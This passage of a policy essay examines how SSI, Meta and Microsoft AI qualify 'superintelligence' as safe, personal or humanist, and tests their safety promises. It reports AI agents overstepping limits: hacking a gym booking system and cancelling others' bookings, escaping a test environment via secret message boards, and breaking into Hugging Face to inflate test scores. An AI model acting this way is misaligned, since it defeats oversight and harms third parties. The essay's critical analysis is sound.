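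In his objection, Patel accepted the large assumption that the AI will be sentient. If AIs are sentient, he argued, there will eventually be trillions of them, and humans will be a tiny minority of the beings that such a system cares about. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one and offered it as one idea on a short list. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems, though he did not know how to impose one. He warned that a powerful enough system that single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal might produce results that people would not like.

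These remarks make it harder to know what "safe" excludes. A perfectly obedient machine that cared about nobody would be safe if the word means controllable, but not if it means caring. A machine that cared about all sentient beings might refuse an order to shut down other AIs, and would then not be safe in the first sense. The distinction also matters outside the company, because the Statement on Superintelligence calls for consensus that the work can be done "safely and controllably".

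Sutskever was also wary of an arrangement that sounds much like Meta's promise, in which every person has an AI that does their bidding. The AI might earn money for its owner, represent them in politics and send back a short report for approval, at which point, he said, the person would no longer be a participant.

### A first model?

The meaning of "superintelligence" in the company's name has also become looser. Sutskever told Patel that he might produce "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He agreed when Patel summed this up as a mind that can learn to do every job. Such a system would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence until it had done a good deal of learning after its release.

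In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first language model within days. According to rumors, the model can update its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, while it reads a document. Sutskever had said nothing, so neither the launch nor the feature was certain.

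In 2024 Sutskever promised that the company would "not do anything else" before safe superintelligence. This is the one part of the founding plan that outsiders can easily check. If the company releases a language model, it will have to present the model as the promised superintelligence or admit that the plan has changed. An eager learner would be easier to present as superintelligence than a finished expert. What Sutskever told Patel included good reasons to change the plan, but the July 2026 announcement with Nvidia still describes a straight-shot laboratory with "one goal and one product".

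A model that keeps learning would also be difficult to certify. It might pass a safety test before release and then change in use, making the result out of date. Globes mentions experts who think this kind of learning should make the model safer, but reports that it is "not at all certain" that the company has built a safer model.

### A research program and a race

Read charitably, the name describes a research program that Sutskever was committed to before the company existed. His work on Superalignment and his 2023 nuclear comparison are good evidence for this.

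However, the name describes work still to come. Sutskever told Reuters in September 2024 that "the most important superintelligence safety work" would take place once the company had climbed its mountain and the paradigm had changed (*Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup Safe Superintelligence*, The Star, 2024). That is hard to reconcile with safety always remaining ahead, unless the company means to stop at the top of the mountain until the work is finished.

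His research since then has centered on generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to unfamiliar situations. He suggests that poor generalization may be part of what makes alignment difficult, because a system may learn human values and then apply them unreliably in new circumstances. If he is right, progress on generalization would make AI safer. It would certainly make AI more capable, so even a laboratory that cared nothing for safety would have good reason to do the same research.

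This gives some support to the less charitable view that the name makes it respectable to race toward superintelligence. A researcher with misgivings about the race might join a company called Safe Superintelligence and feel that she was on the right side of it. There are public signs of the company's speed, but no comparable signs of progress on safety. Its valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to about $30 billion in its next funding round, though it had no product. The deal with Nvidia should increase its computing power tenfold, and Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* cites a Bloomberg report that the deal was worth $5 billion.

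It is less clear that the word "safe" attracted the money. JNS describes Sutskever as the main reason venture capitalists were investing, and he might have raised as much without "safe" in the company's name. The word's effect on recruits is plausible but untested.

The company's nearest thing to a reply is still its founding promise that safety will stay ahead and that commercial pressure will not interfere. When Patel asked what distinguished its plan for making superintelligence go well, Sutskever said it was mainly the "technical approach". He expected all the leading developers to converge on a similar alignment strategy as AI became more powerful, and to want their first superintelligence to care for sentient life or people, to be democratic, or some combination of these. If he is right, all of them will eventually be aiming at "safe superintelligence", and the name will no longer set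 his company apart.

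## "Personal" superintelligence: Meta

Sutskever worried that people with an AI to do their bidding would stop taking part in their own affairs, but Zuckerberg expects the reverse. In a letter Meta published in July 2025, he promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them reach their goals, create things and "be a better friend to those you care about". The label "personal" describes who directs the system, but not whether people could stop it.

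### The letter of July 2025

Zuckerberg wrote that 200 years ago, 90% of people farmed to survive, and that technology has since freed much of humanity for other pursuits. He said superintelligence could take this further if people directed it toward what they value. He contrasted this with the plans of unnamed "others in the industry" who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, after which humanity will live "on a dole of its output".

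Zuckerberg contrasted "personal" superintelligence with a "centralized" kind. "Centralized" is a rather mild word, but he made it frightening by adding that people would live on a dole, since those who had lost their work would depend on whoever owned the superintelligence. He used the contrast to answer two common criticisms of AI developers, that they will destroy jobs and that they will gather too much power. But he quoted no rival, so readers could not check whether any laboratory holds the view he described.

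Zuckerberg gave safety two sentences in the letter. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it released as open source, but he did not say what the concerns were. He had opened the letter by reporting "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", which he presented as a sign that superintelligence was near and did not mention again. Self-improvement is one of the main ways people fear losing control of AI, because a system that redesigns itself may change faster than its makers can check it. Zuckerberg responded to fears about losing jobs but not to the fear that nobody could switch the system off.

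The caution about open source fits poorly with the "personal" label, since anyone can download, run and change an openly released model, which is about as personal as AI can get. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, recalled that a year earlier Zuckerberg had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep a few companies from holding all the power. Even then, he had said on a podcast that a large change in capabilities might make open release unsafe. Nolan also pointed to a commercial reason for keeping models private, since rivals can copy open ones.

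### From general intelligence to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta planned to give everyone advanced AI before it adopted the label "personal". When Zuckerberg made general intelligence the company's goal in January 2024, VentureBeat reported that he planned to "open source it responsibly, and make it widely available". Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, reports Zuckerberg's explanation that he chose the term "general intelligence" to appeal to top researchers, many of whom, he said, prefer "the more ambitious problems". The new goal was a change of tone for Meta, whose former head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, had dismissed AGI as "technobabble".

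In June 2025 Zuckerberg named the new division Meta Superintelligence Labs. In his memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) printed in full, he described Meta's vision as "personal superintelligence for everyone" in the sentence before the name, and he repeated the phrase near the end. He was therefore already using "personal" when he announced the name, rather than adding it a month later to soften a name that had been badly received. The memo introduced eleven researchers with experience at rival laboratories and did not mention safety. Meta used "personal" to describe the product but left it out of the laboratory's name, which would make sense if researchers are drawn to the ambition and customers want to know what they will get.

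By January 2026, "personal" had also come to mean something closer to "personalized". After Meta's quarterly results, Zuckerberg described an AI that understands people's history, interests, content and relationships, according to Excélsior's *La superinteligencia personal explicada*. He expected it to adapt their social media feeds to their goals and help them shop. An AI can use detailed knowledge of a person without following that person's instructions, as targeted advertising does.

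### Alexandr Wang before and after joining Meta

Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead the new division. In March 2025, a few months before he joined, Wang had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that a state's bid for dominance through AI would invite sabotage. Rivals would have reason to act because a state that controlled a vastly superior AI could dominate them, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. They might begin by spying and tampering with model training, then attack the data centers' power or cooling, and at worst fire missiles at the data centers.

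The three authors were warning about bids for dominance, and they wanted governments to spare data centers that only run consumer services. "Personal superintelligence" sounds like a consumer service. But Meta also trains the underlying models, and under the inspections the authors proposed, a data center's activity would matter more than its owner's label.

Hendrycks and colleagues also rejected several ideas that Zuckerberg would later defend. They disputed the argument that wide access to AI helps defenders, saying that attackers have the advantage in biology, where cures take longer to develop than threats, and in critical infrastructure, where software can go unrepaired for years. They called a policy of no restrictions on developers, chips or open models "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy". Like Zuckerberg, they disliked monopoly, and they opposed a single government project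 to build superintelligence first. Zuckerberg does not go as far as the policy they attacked, because he supports export controls on chips. Wang may have changed his mind since then.

Wang gave his own definition of personal superintelligence at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026), it is "AI that knows you, your goals, your interests" and helps with whatever you are doing, such as keeping to a health plan or finding a venue for an event. A good human secretary could do most of this, and the definition doesn't require a machine that outperforms people. "Personal" may therefore work like "fake" here, marking something that isn't really superintelligence.

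Wang expected the audience to doubt that Meta would act responsibly, and asked them to "take us at our incentives". He argued that people will not give an AI intimate access to their lives if it behaves badly, so a careless Meta would lose them to its competitors. He also cited Meta's published evaluations and its testing before release. Observer noted that Meta was then defending itself in a Los Angeles trial over claims that its business practices had fueled social media addiction. Wang responded to the worry about addiction by saying that personal superintelligence would make people more active.

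Competition gives Meta a reason to fix faults its customers notice, but a weaker reason to prevent harm to anyone else. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his AI agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the reservation system and canceled other people's bookings. (The article doesn't identify the agent as Meta's.) On a narrow view, the agent served its customer very well. And if a failure were catastrophic, customers would have no time to leave.

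### Balance of power

Zuckerberg turned the label into a theory of safety in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published in August 2026. He based the theory on "individual empowerment as the source of prosperity", invention as the main purpose of superintelligence, and "balance of power as the foundation of safety". In a shorter version for the *Wall Street Journal*, he said the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. The campaign for a prohibition is about whether superintelligence will exist.

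He found it surprising that talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom", and could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. That is a fair question for his rivals, though some would reply that others will build it anyway, with less care.

His own argument is that people want incompatible things, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them, however perfect the technology. Democracies handle conflict by letting people and institutions check one another. He concluded that the safest course is to give everyone a superintelligence. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

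The lawyers balance each other only if they are about equally good. Zuckerberg promised a free version for billions of people, but those who want more computing power will pay for it through an auction. A rich litigant could then buy an AI lawyer that thinks longer. The example also assumes that each side can counter the other's moves, which Hendrycks and colleagues denied for engineered diseases.

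He expected superintelligence to be more useful for inventing new things than for automating existing work, because computing power will always be limited and inventions may be worth more. He predicted that employment would grow over time. He also expected small groups of people with personal agents to run companies "at significant scale". This could create many new firms, as he hoped, but each would need fewer employees, so a superintelligence that takes orders from individuals may still replace many workers.

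### More capable agents in more hands

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* makes the most serious criticism of the essay, that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a matter of who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems. If so, he is offering what Stevenson called a persuasive definition of "safety". The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's competitors, but readers can check the criticism against the essay.

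Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote him asking why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Platformer reports that Meta's own vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who asked the US government in July to develop a framework for slowing AI development.

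Zuckerberg responded to concerns about misuse by writing that defenders would have more computing power than attackers, and that widely used open-source software had proved more secure because more people could find its faults. He proposed that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems before the models were released. This would help where the government can find and repair a weakness in time.

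He was less definite about biology. He argued that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and that physical materials may be easier to control than knowledge. If harmful examples began to emerge, he said, "we should adjust our strategy". Platformer objected that he never explained how this would work for a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The objection seems right, because waiting for the first examples is reasonable when they are likely to be small, and a pandemic might not be small.

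### Self-improving systems

Unlike the letter, the essay has a section on keeping control of superintelligence, in which Zuckerberg described a dilemma. A laboratory will fall behind if it doesn't let its AI use substantial computing power to improve itself. But a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and so become more powerful than everyone else combined.

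Zuckerberg's solution is for companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement and still devote the "significant majority" to people's own goals. His figure of 100 shows how hard this would be. If a self-improving system with a fraction *f* of the world's computing power uses it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, it outweighs the rest once 100*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, which happens when *f* passes 1/101, or just under 1%. Even reserving 98% of the hardware for people would not preserve the balance unless the improvements also reached their agents quickly, and Zuckerberg did not explain how that would happen.

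Zuckerberg was more confident about alignment. He reasoned that billions of people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions do adopt them, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But people often use things they don't much trust. Digital Trends cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which only 8% of Americans had high confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, yet more than a billion people worldwide use Meta AI each month. A personal agent would need more trust than a chatbot does, but even well-earned trust would be limited evidence of alignment. Zuckerberg's own agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, and its good behavior on that task is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave while redesigning itself.

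He also conceded that a self-improving AI is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". He thought this was not harmful in itself as long as people held the balance of power, and he wanted all laboratories to watch such systems and coordinate if they saw signs of harmful behavior. This addresses the fear of losing control, but it depends on laboratories noticing the signs in time and on competitors agreeing to act. The label "personal" is also hard to apply to one of the systems that, by his account, Meta would need to run, a superintelligence that nobody directs.

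### A billion agents on one model

Suppose Meta upgrades its assistant to superintelligence and a billion people each direct their own agent. These agents would be "personal" in the everyday sense, because the label excludes a single machine that pursues one plan for everybody. But every agent would run on Meta's model, under Meta's rules. Meta would decide which requests they refuse, and could change all of them overnight. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that "access is not power", and Digital Trends describes what users would get as an assistant "built and governed somewhere else".

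The arrangement also does badly by Zuckerberg's own theory. Agents that share a model are likely to share its faults, and if they all misunderstand something in the same way, none will correct the others. He partly recognized this when he wrote that several laboratories with different values would strengthen the balance. Agents may also cooperate when they are supposed to be under control. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, then recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them. The comparison is loose because those agents were not working for a billion people with conflicting goals, but it gives some reason to doubt that separate agents will naturally check one another.

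Meta would decide whether its agents are personal enough, though Zuckerberg offered some limits on its power. The independent directors on Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This could restrain Zuckerberg, who acknowledged that Meta is a "founder-controlled company". But as he described it, the board's power covers releases. A review at that stage would come too late to prevent what he called the most dangerous scenario, in which a laboratory trains powerful models and keeps them for itself.

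Zuckerberg promised a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. That would answer much of the criticism in Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg Already Knows Your Life*, which objected in 2025 that a company with so much information about people wanted its AI to run their lives. But keeping data from Meta would not limit what the company can decide. WhatsApp, his model for the private mode, encrypts people's messages, yet Zimo's *Meta ima jedno tajno oružje u AI utrci i namjerava ga upotrijebiti* reports that Meta has built its AI into all its main apps and offers very few ways to turn it off.

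Meta's best answer is to let people run the model themselves. On the day of the essay, it released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Zuckerberg lays out Meta's new vision for AI* (2026), people can modify it without Meta's approval, and a model on a user's own device can read private files without sending them to a company's servers. But Muse Glimmer is not a superintelligence, and Zuckerberg promised to release only "some" open models. Releasing a more powerful one would make the system more personal by giving users more control, but it would also make misuse harder for Meta to stop, because the company could not take the model back.

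Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters, but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed, even open ones. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly rejected the choice between a superintelligence that an elite controls and one that Meta hands out. Governments could require independent audits or make companies liable for the harm their products cause, and either would give someone outside Meta a say in whether its agents deserve the label "personal."

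"Personal" is easier to test than "safe", because a user's interests and Meta's sometimes conflict in ways an outsider can observe. Zuckerberg has said Meta's shopping agents will help people find products from the businesses in its catalog. A tester could ask an agent for the cheapest pair of shoes when the cheapest seller is not in the catalog. If the agent regularly hid that seller, Meta would have trouble claiming the customer was directing the agent.

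## "Humanist" superintelligence: Microsoft AI

Suleyman used "humanist" to try to describe what a superintelligence would be unable to do, whereas "personal" describes whom it would work for. In his essay of 6 November 2025, he promised systems that serve people, tend to specialize, have limited autonomy and always stay subordinate to humanity. These commitments are more definite than anything Sutskever or Zuckerberg attached to their labels, but a machine that met all of them might not be a superintelligence.

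### The case for limits

Suleyman began with the question of how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be safe. He did not claim to have solved this problem, and wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer. Developers would have to contain the system, which he explained as securing and controlling it, and align it, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. Because the system would keep improving itself, they would have to do both "in perpetuity", and so would every other laboratory and government.

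He responded by proposing a series of specialized systems, each with "real restrictions on autonomy", which he argued would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than one machine that could do everything. This is a reasonable engineering argument, since a system that can only read medical scans has fewer ways to cause a disaster.

Elsewhere, Suleyman promised much more. He wrote that humanist superintelligence would always serve people's interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research", and that it could not open a Pandora's box. If nobody knows how to guarantee control, he can only have been stating a hope or a definition. As a definition, it means that a system that escaped control would not count as humanist, which does nothing to prevent an escape.

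He was more careful about what should happen if the project went wrong. He wrote that technology is a failure if it does not help people live happier and healthier lives, and that people should reject it. He twice asked who would judge this but named nobody, though he said accountability and oversight were welcome.

Suleyman also worried that cautious developers might lose to careless ones because less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, which he described as a collective action problem. In the same part of the essay, he invited discussion of "societal boundaries, norms and laws" and argued that companies and governments would have to coordinate. A company that accepts limits has an interest in its rivals accepting them too, whether it adopted them from conviction or for advantage.

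### Whether "humanist" cancels "superintelligence"

Suleyman defined superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks, then wrote that the humanist kind is not "designed to beat all humans at all tasks". By his own definition, a system that only diagnosed patients would not be a superintelligence. "Humanist" would then indicate that a system is not a superintelligence, just as "fake" in "fake gun" indicates that the object is not a gun.

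Suleyman lowered the standard of performance as well as the number of tasks. He expected a "medical superintelligence" within a few years that would have "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics" and be strong at planning and prediction in clinics. Bostrom allows for a superintelligence in a single field, but still requires it to greatly exceed human experts there. A system that matched the best specialists across all of medicine would be enormously useful, but matching people at a set of tasks is closer to what Suleyman meant by AGI.

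However, he did not commit Microsoft to staying within a few fields. He wrote that humanist superintelligence "begins" with specific problems and that its systems "tend towards" the domain specific. One of his three examples, a companion that would help anyone who wants one to learn, get things done and feel supported, covers most of life. Another is clean energy, where he imagined AI helping to design materials, run supply chains and achieve fusion power. If one assistant could call on specialized systems for medicine, energy and a few dozen other fields, the combination might be about as general as the machine he rejected.

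"Humanist superintelligence" could therefore mean a set of expert tools or something close to actual superintelligence. Microsoft had already built Suleyman's main example, so it should help settle which meaning is right.

### MAI-DxO

The example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Nori and colleagues at Microsoft AI described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into diagnostic exercises. A doctor or an AI reads a short summary of the case, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model acting as gatekeeper reveals a finding only when asked for it, and each visit and test adds to the total cost.

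MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs another company's language model. It has the model play a panel of doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, while others choose tests, argue against the favored diagnosis or watch the cost. For comparison, the researchers recruited 21 generalist physicians from the United States and the United Kingdom, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians worked on the 56 most recent cases and could not use search engines, language models or other sources of medical information.

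| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses | Approximate cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (average) | 20% | $3,000 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 79% | $7,900 |
| MAI-DxO directing o3 | 80% | $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO directing o3, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,200 |

Suleyman's summary of these results is more flattering to MAI-DxO than the study is. He wrote that human doctors "max out at about 20%", but 20% was their average. He also followed the 85% figure with the claim that doctors need to order many more expensive tests, but MAI-DxO was cheaper than the doctors only in the setting that reached 80%. In its most accurate setting, it cost more than twice as much.

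The gap in accuracy is still very large, though the test conditions probably explain part of it. A family doctor who met one of these patients would look things up and might refer the patient to a specialist. The journal also chooses cases because they are puzzling. None of the patients was healthy, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in healthy people. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that performance on everyday complaints might differ.

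On its own, o3, a general-purpose model, was almost as accurate as the standard version of MAI-DxO, so the orchestrator mainly reduced the cost. MAI-DxO specializes in medicine only in that Microsoft uses it for medicine. The model inside it can also write software and draft contracts. Suleyman's argument that specialized systems are easier to contain would apply to a model without those other abilities, but an orchestrator leaves them in place and restricts only what people ask the model to do.

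### The agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft had a contractual reason to rely on OpenAI's models, because its old agreement with OpenAI kept it out of AGI research until October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the companies capped the size of Microsoft's own models, using a rough measure of the computing power used to train them. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told the magazine.

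The revised agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s vision for Humanist superintelligence* reports that Microsoft also keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models OpenAI develops after reaching AGI. Microsoft could therefore hold its own models to strict limits and still sell a far more general system from OpenAI.

In November 2025 the limits had little effect on Microsoft, because it had no frontier model of its own to restrict. Suleyman expected his team to need "a good year or two" to produce one, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). In September 2026 he was aiming for Microsoft to release state-of-the-art models by 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. If the team succeeds, Microsoft will have to decide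 whether to hold back a model that could compete with the best.

### Containment and red lines

Suleyman has repeatedly said that Microsoft would show restraint in developing superintelligence. When he announced the team, he said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). In December 2025, he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that could escape human control. In an article for Business & Finance, he wrote that the project aimed to avoid "an unbounded entity with total autonomy".

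The promise to stop is the strongest of these, because it would require Microsoft to give up something it had already spent money on. But it works only if someone recognizes the danger before the system escapes human control, and Suleyman gave no measurement that would trigger a halt. The wording in *Business & Finance* is weaker than it sounds, since an AI could have a great deal of autonomy without total autonomy.

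In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. They took information that helped them score higher on the test. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown’*, Suleyman called the attack "a warning shot" and said it was time for laboratories to coordinate. Microsoft AI was already writing rules for its own models.

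### The draft code of conduct

Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. The document is 37 pages long, or about 15,000 words. According to Hindustan Times, it took five or six months to write. Microsoft therefore began in March or April, well before the attack on Hugging Face, although the attack may have influenced the published text.

Most of the code deals with control. Models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown. They may not set their own goals, extend a task beyond what the people in charge have authorized, or deceive users. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that models must also communicate in ways people can easily understand, so that researchers or automated monitors can follow what they are doing. This applies to messages between agents and to a model's chain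 of thought, the intermediate text it writes while working through a problem.

Some prohibitions apply no matter who instructs the model. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* describes "Absolute Constraints" on matters such as weapons capable of mass harm, child safety and large-scale manipulation. The policies of the operator, the business that offers the model to its customers or staff, rank below these constraints, followed by the individual user's preferences. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* also lists offensive cyber operations and attempts to evade human oversight as prohibited.

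Other rules concern the model's effect on its user. Models should discourage emotional attachment and excessive dependence, and should not flatter people at the expense of accuracy. 第一财经's *微软：人比AI更重要* (2026) reports that they should strengthen people's ability to reflect, plan and take responsibility for their own decisions. They should not do the work for someone whose main purpose is to learn. These rules come closest to the ordinary meaning of "humanist". They also restrict behavior a company might profit from, since a user who depends on a chatbot comes back to it often.

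The code's title leaves out "superintelligence", but NDTV Profit reports that the text keeps "Humanist Superintelligence" as the longer-term ambition. The shorter name may just be accurate, because the code will first apply to models that nobody expects to be superintelligent. It also lets Microsoft start using "humanist" for products it can sell now.

The text is less clear about what Microsoft has given up. Humanist AI, according to the passage that The Straits Times quotes, "rejects the race to produce an all-purpose superintelligence that could evade these safeguards". This rules out building any all-purpose superintelligence only if Microsoft believes that every such system could evade them. Otherwise, Microsoft remains free to build one it considers controllable. In the next sentence of the code, Microsoft accepts a possible compromise on "ultimate generality, autonomy or capability",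 but a system could fall short of "ultimate" and still have a great deal of each.

### Failing a task

Under the code, a model that cannot finish a task without breaking a rule should leave it unfinished. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft designed this rule to prevent events like the attack on Hugging Face. If training rewards an agent only for its score on a test, a security barrier is just another obstacle to the reward. Microsoft's rule removes the incentive to break through the barrier by counting that as failure, even if the agent then produces the right answer.

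This works only if somebody notices the violation. A model that learned to break rules undetected would still collect its reward, which is presumably one reason Microsoft also forbids models to hide their reasoning. The two rules depend on each other, and a model must still follow both after training. Microsoft acknowledges that written objectives alone cannot ensure alignment and that models may behave differently in unfamiliar situations. NDTV Profit reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and does not present it as a guarantee of how its current models behave.

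The rule also has a drawback for users. In one of Microsoft's test scenarios, a model has to stop partway through a file transfer without reversing the completed steps, because undoing them would be another unauthorized action. The user is left with half the files in each place and has to sort them out. For most office work, keeping a person in charge is worth this inconvenience. In a hospital or a power grid, a half-finished operation might be more dangerous than a finished one, and Microsoft would need to plan for that before using the rule there.

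### Evaluations and consultation

Microsoft plans to test its models against the code with a program called Humanist AI Evaluations. According to InfoCom, the first version covers 15 basic behaviors, from transparency to support for human autonomy. The evaluators divide each behavior into smaller features and score a model's responses on these. One scenario tests whether a model makes clear that it is artificial when a lonely user wants an emotional bond. Others test whether it refuses to make a major personal decision for someone, and whether it avoids giving false reassurance.

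If Microsoft published the scores, outsiders could use such tests to say that a particular model had failed to be humanist. Specific rules also make rhetorical entrapment easier, because critics could quote one and point to a model that broke it. Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Meta has offered anything as specific for its own label.

But the tests are Microsoft's own, and its MAI-Thinking-1 model generated the synthetic conversations used as examples in the code's appendix. Conversations are a good test of whether a model flatters people, but a weaker test of what hundreds of agents would do with access to real computer systems, which was the danger in July. Microsoft admits that many of the behaviors can conflict and that nobody yet has good measures of human flourishing.

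Microsoft held focus groups and consulted experts in law, ethics, philosophy and other fields before opening the six-week consultation on the draft, which it has not yet used in training. According to ITPro, it asked the public, among other things, how to make "human flourishing" more concrete, how situations with several agents change things, and "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" The last is the right question to ask about a qualifying label, and readers will be able to judge how seriously Microsoft meant it when the company publishes the revision.

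The company promised that revision for the end of 2026, and by mid-November it did not appear to have released one. On 17 November Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced a separate project with more than 40 organizations, the AI Transparency Initiative, to develop open standards for securing and monitoring AI models and agents. In its press release, Microsoft (2026) described the project's principle as "Greater AI autonomy requires greater transparency". The essay had proposed restricting autonomy, whereas the initiative is meant to support monitoring as autonomy increases. The two approaches are compatible, since an agent can act alone on a task that a person has authorized, but the emphasis has moved toward how business customers already use agents.

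### Subordinate to whom?

The code opens with the premise that "people matter more than AI." The software developer Manton Reece (2026) wrote on his blog that he liked the draft because he read it as rejecting the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer. In practice, a model cannot be subordinate to people in general, because they want different things. Microsoft settles these conflicts by putting its own constraints first, then the operator and then the user. If an employer and an employee disagree about what a workplace assistant should do, the employer's policy normally prevails.

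Nadella interpreted human control in a similar way. He wrote that pursuing superintelligence is worthwhile only if the AI helps humanity and stays "under human control", according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*. 第一财经 reports that he then argued that companies should keep full control of their own knowledge and be able to build it into models they control, without depending on a single provider. This argument resembles Zuckerberg's case for distributing power, with businesses in place of individuals, and it also closely matches what Microsoft sells.

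Another gap in the code is that it covers only the models Microsoft builds itself. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* notes that the company has positioned these models as an alternative to the OpenAI technology it has relied on for years. The OpenAI models in Microsoft's products do not have to follow the code. The version of MAI-DxO that Nori and colleagues tested would not have to either, since it ran on o3, although Microsoft could run the same program on its own model.

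### The welfare of AI systems

Other critics object to the premise that humans always matter more than AI. A LessWrong user who shared Suleyman's essay on the forum feared that the development of AI models could become "Factory Farming 2.0", and named Microsoft AI as the first concern. If an AI could suffer, a developer who had already accepted that premise might ignore the suffering, much as farmers have ignored that of animals.

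Microsoft rules this out by assertion. Digital Trends reports that the code describes its models as "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood and welfare for them, while Anthropic says in the document that guides its Claude models that it is uncertain about their moral status. InfoCom reports that Suleyman has called speculation about conscious models "really, really dangerous".

Microsoft's reason for discouraging such speculation is partly practical. The company said publicly that the science of AI consciousness is "far from settled", but that training models to imitate conscious states makes them harder to contain and align. A system that pleads for its life may be harder to switch off, whether or not it feels anything. That is a good argument against training models to act as if they were conscious, but it does not support a flat statement that they are not conscious. Such a statement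 is also hard to reconcile with calling the science unsettled. And if Microsoft trains every model to deny having feelings, the denials will be useless as evidence of whether any model has them.

On this point, "humanist" excludes something that "safe" might allow. Sutskever hoped for an AI that would care about all sentient life. Such an AI would be unacceptable under Microsoft's code, even if it behaved gently.

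### Human roles and white-collar work

Suleyman wrote in his essay that humanist superintelligence "helps support and grow human roles, not take them away". In a statement the same day, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), he described AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it". Three months later, in February 2026, he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months.

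The two positions are not strictly contradictory. Suleyman was forecasting what AI in general would do, and a person can predict a change without wanting it. He was also talking about tasks rather than whole jobs. An accountant who no longer prepares tax returns might spend her time advising clients, and her role could even grow. But if AI takes over most of what she does, her firm may decide it needs fewer accountants.

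Suleyman can also influence the outcome. His forecast period ends between February and August 2027. He wants Microsoft to have state-of-the-art models that year and plans to start using the code then. If he expected automation on this scale and meant his promise about human roles, the code would be the natural place to say how Microsoft's models will differ from others.

None of the reported constraints would stop a company from replacing a department with MAI models. The rules on human agency protect the model's users, for example by keeping it from making their decisions for them, but not the workers it replaces. To find out whether its AI supports human roles, Microsoft would have to track employment at the businesses that adopt it.

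## Earlier qualifying labels and the prohibitions that followed

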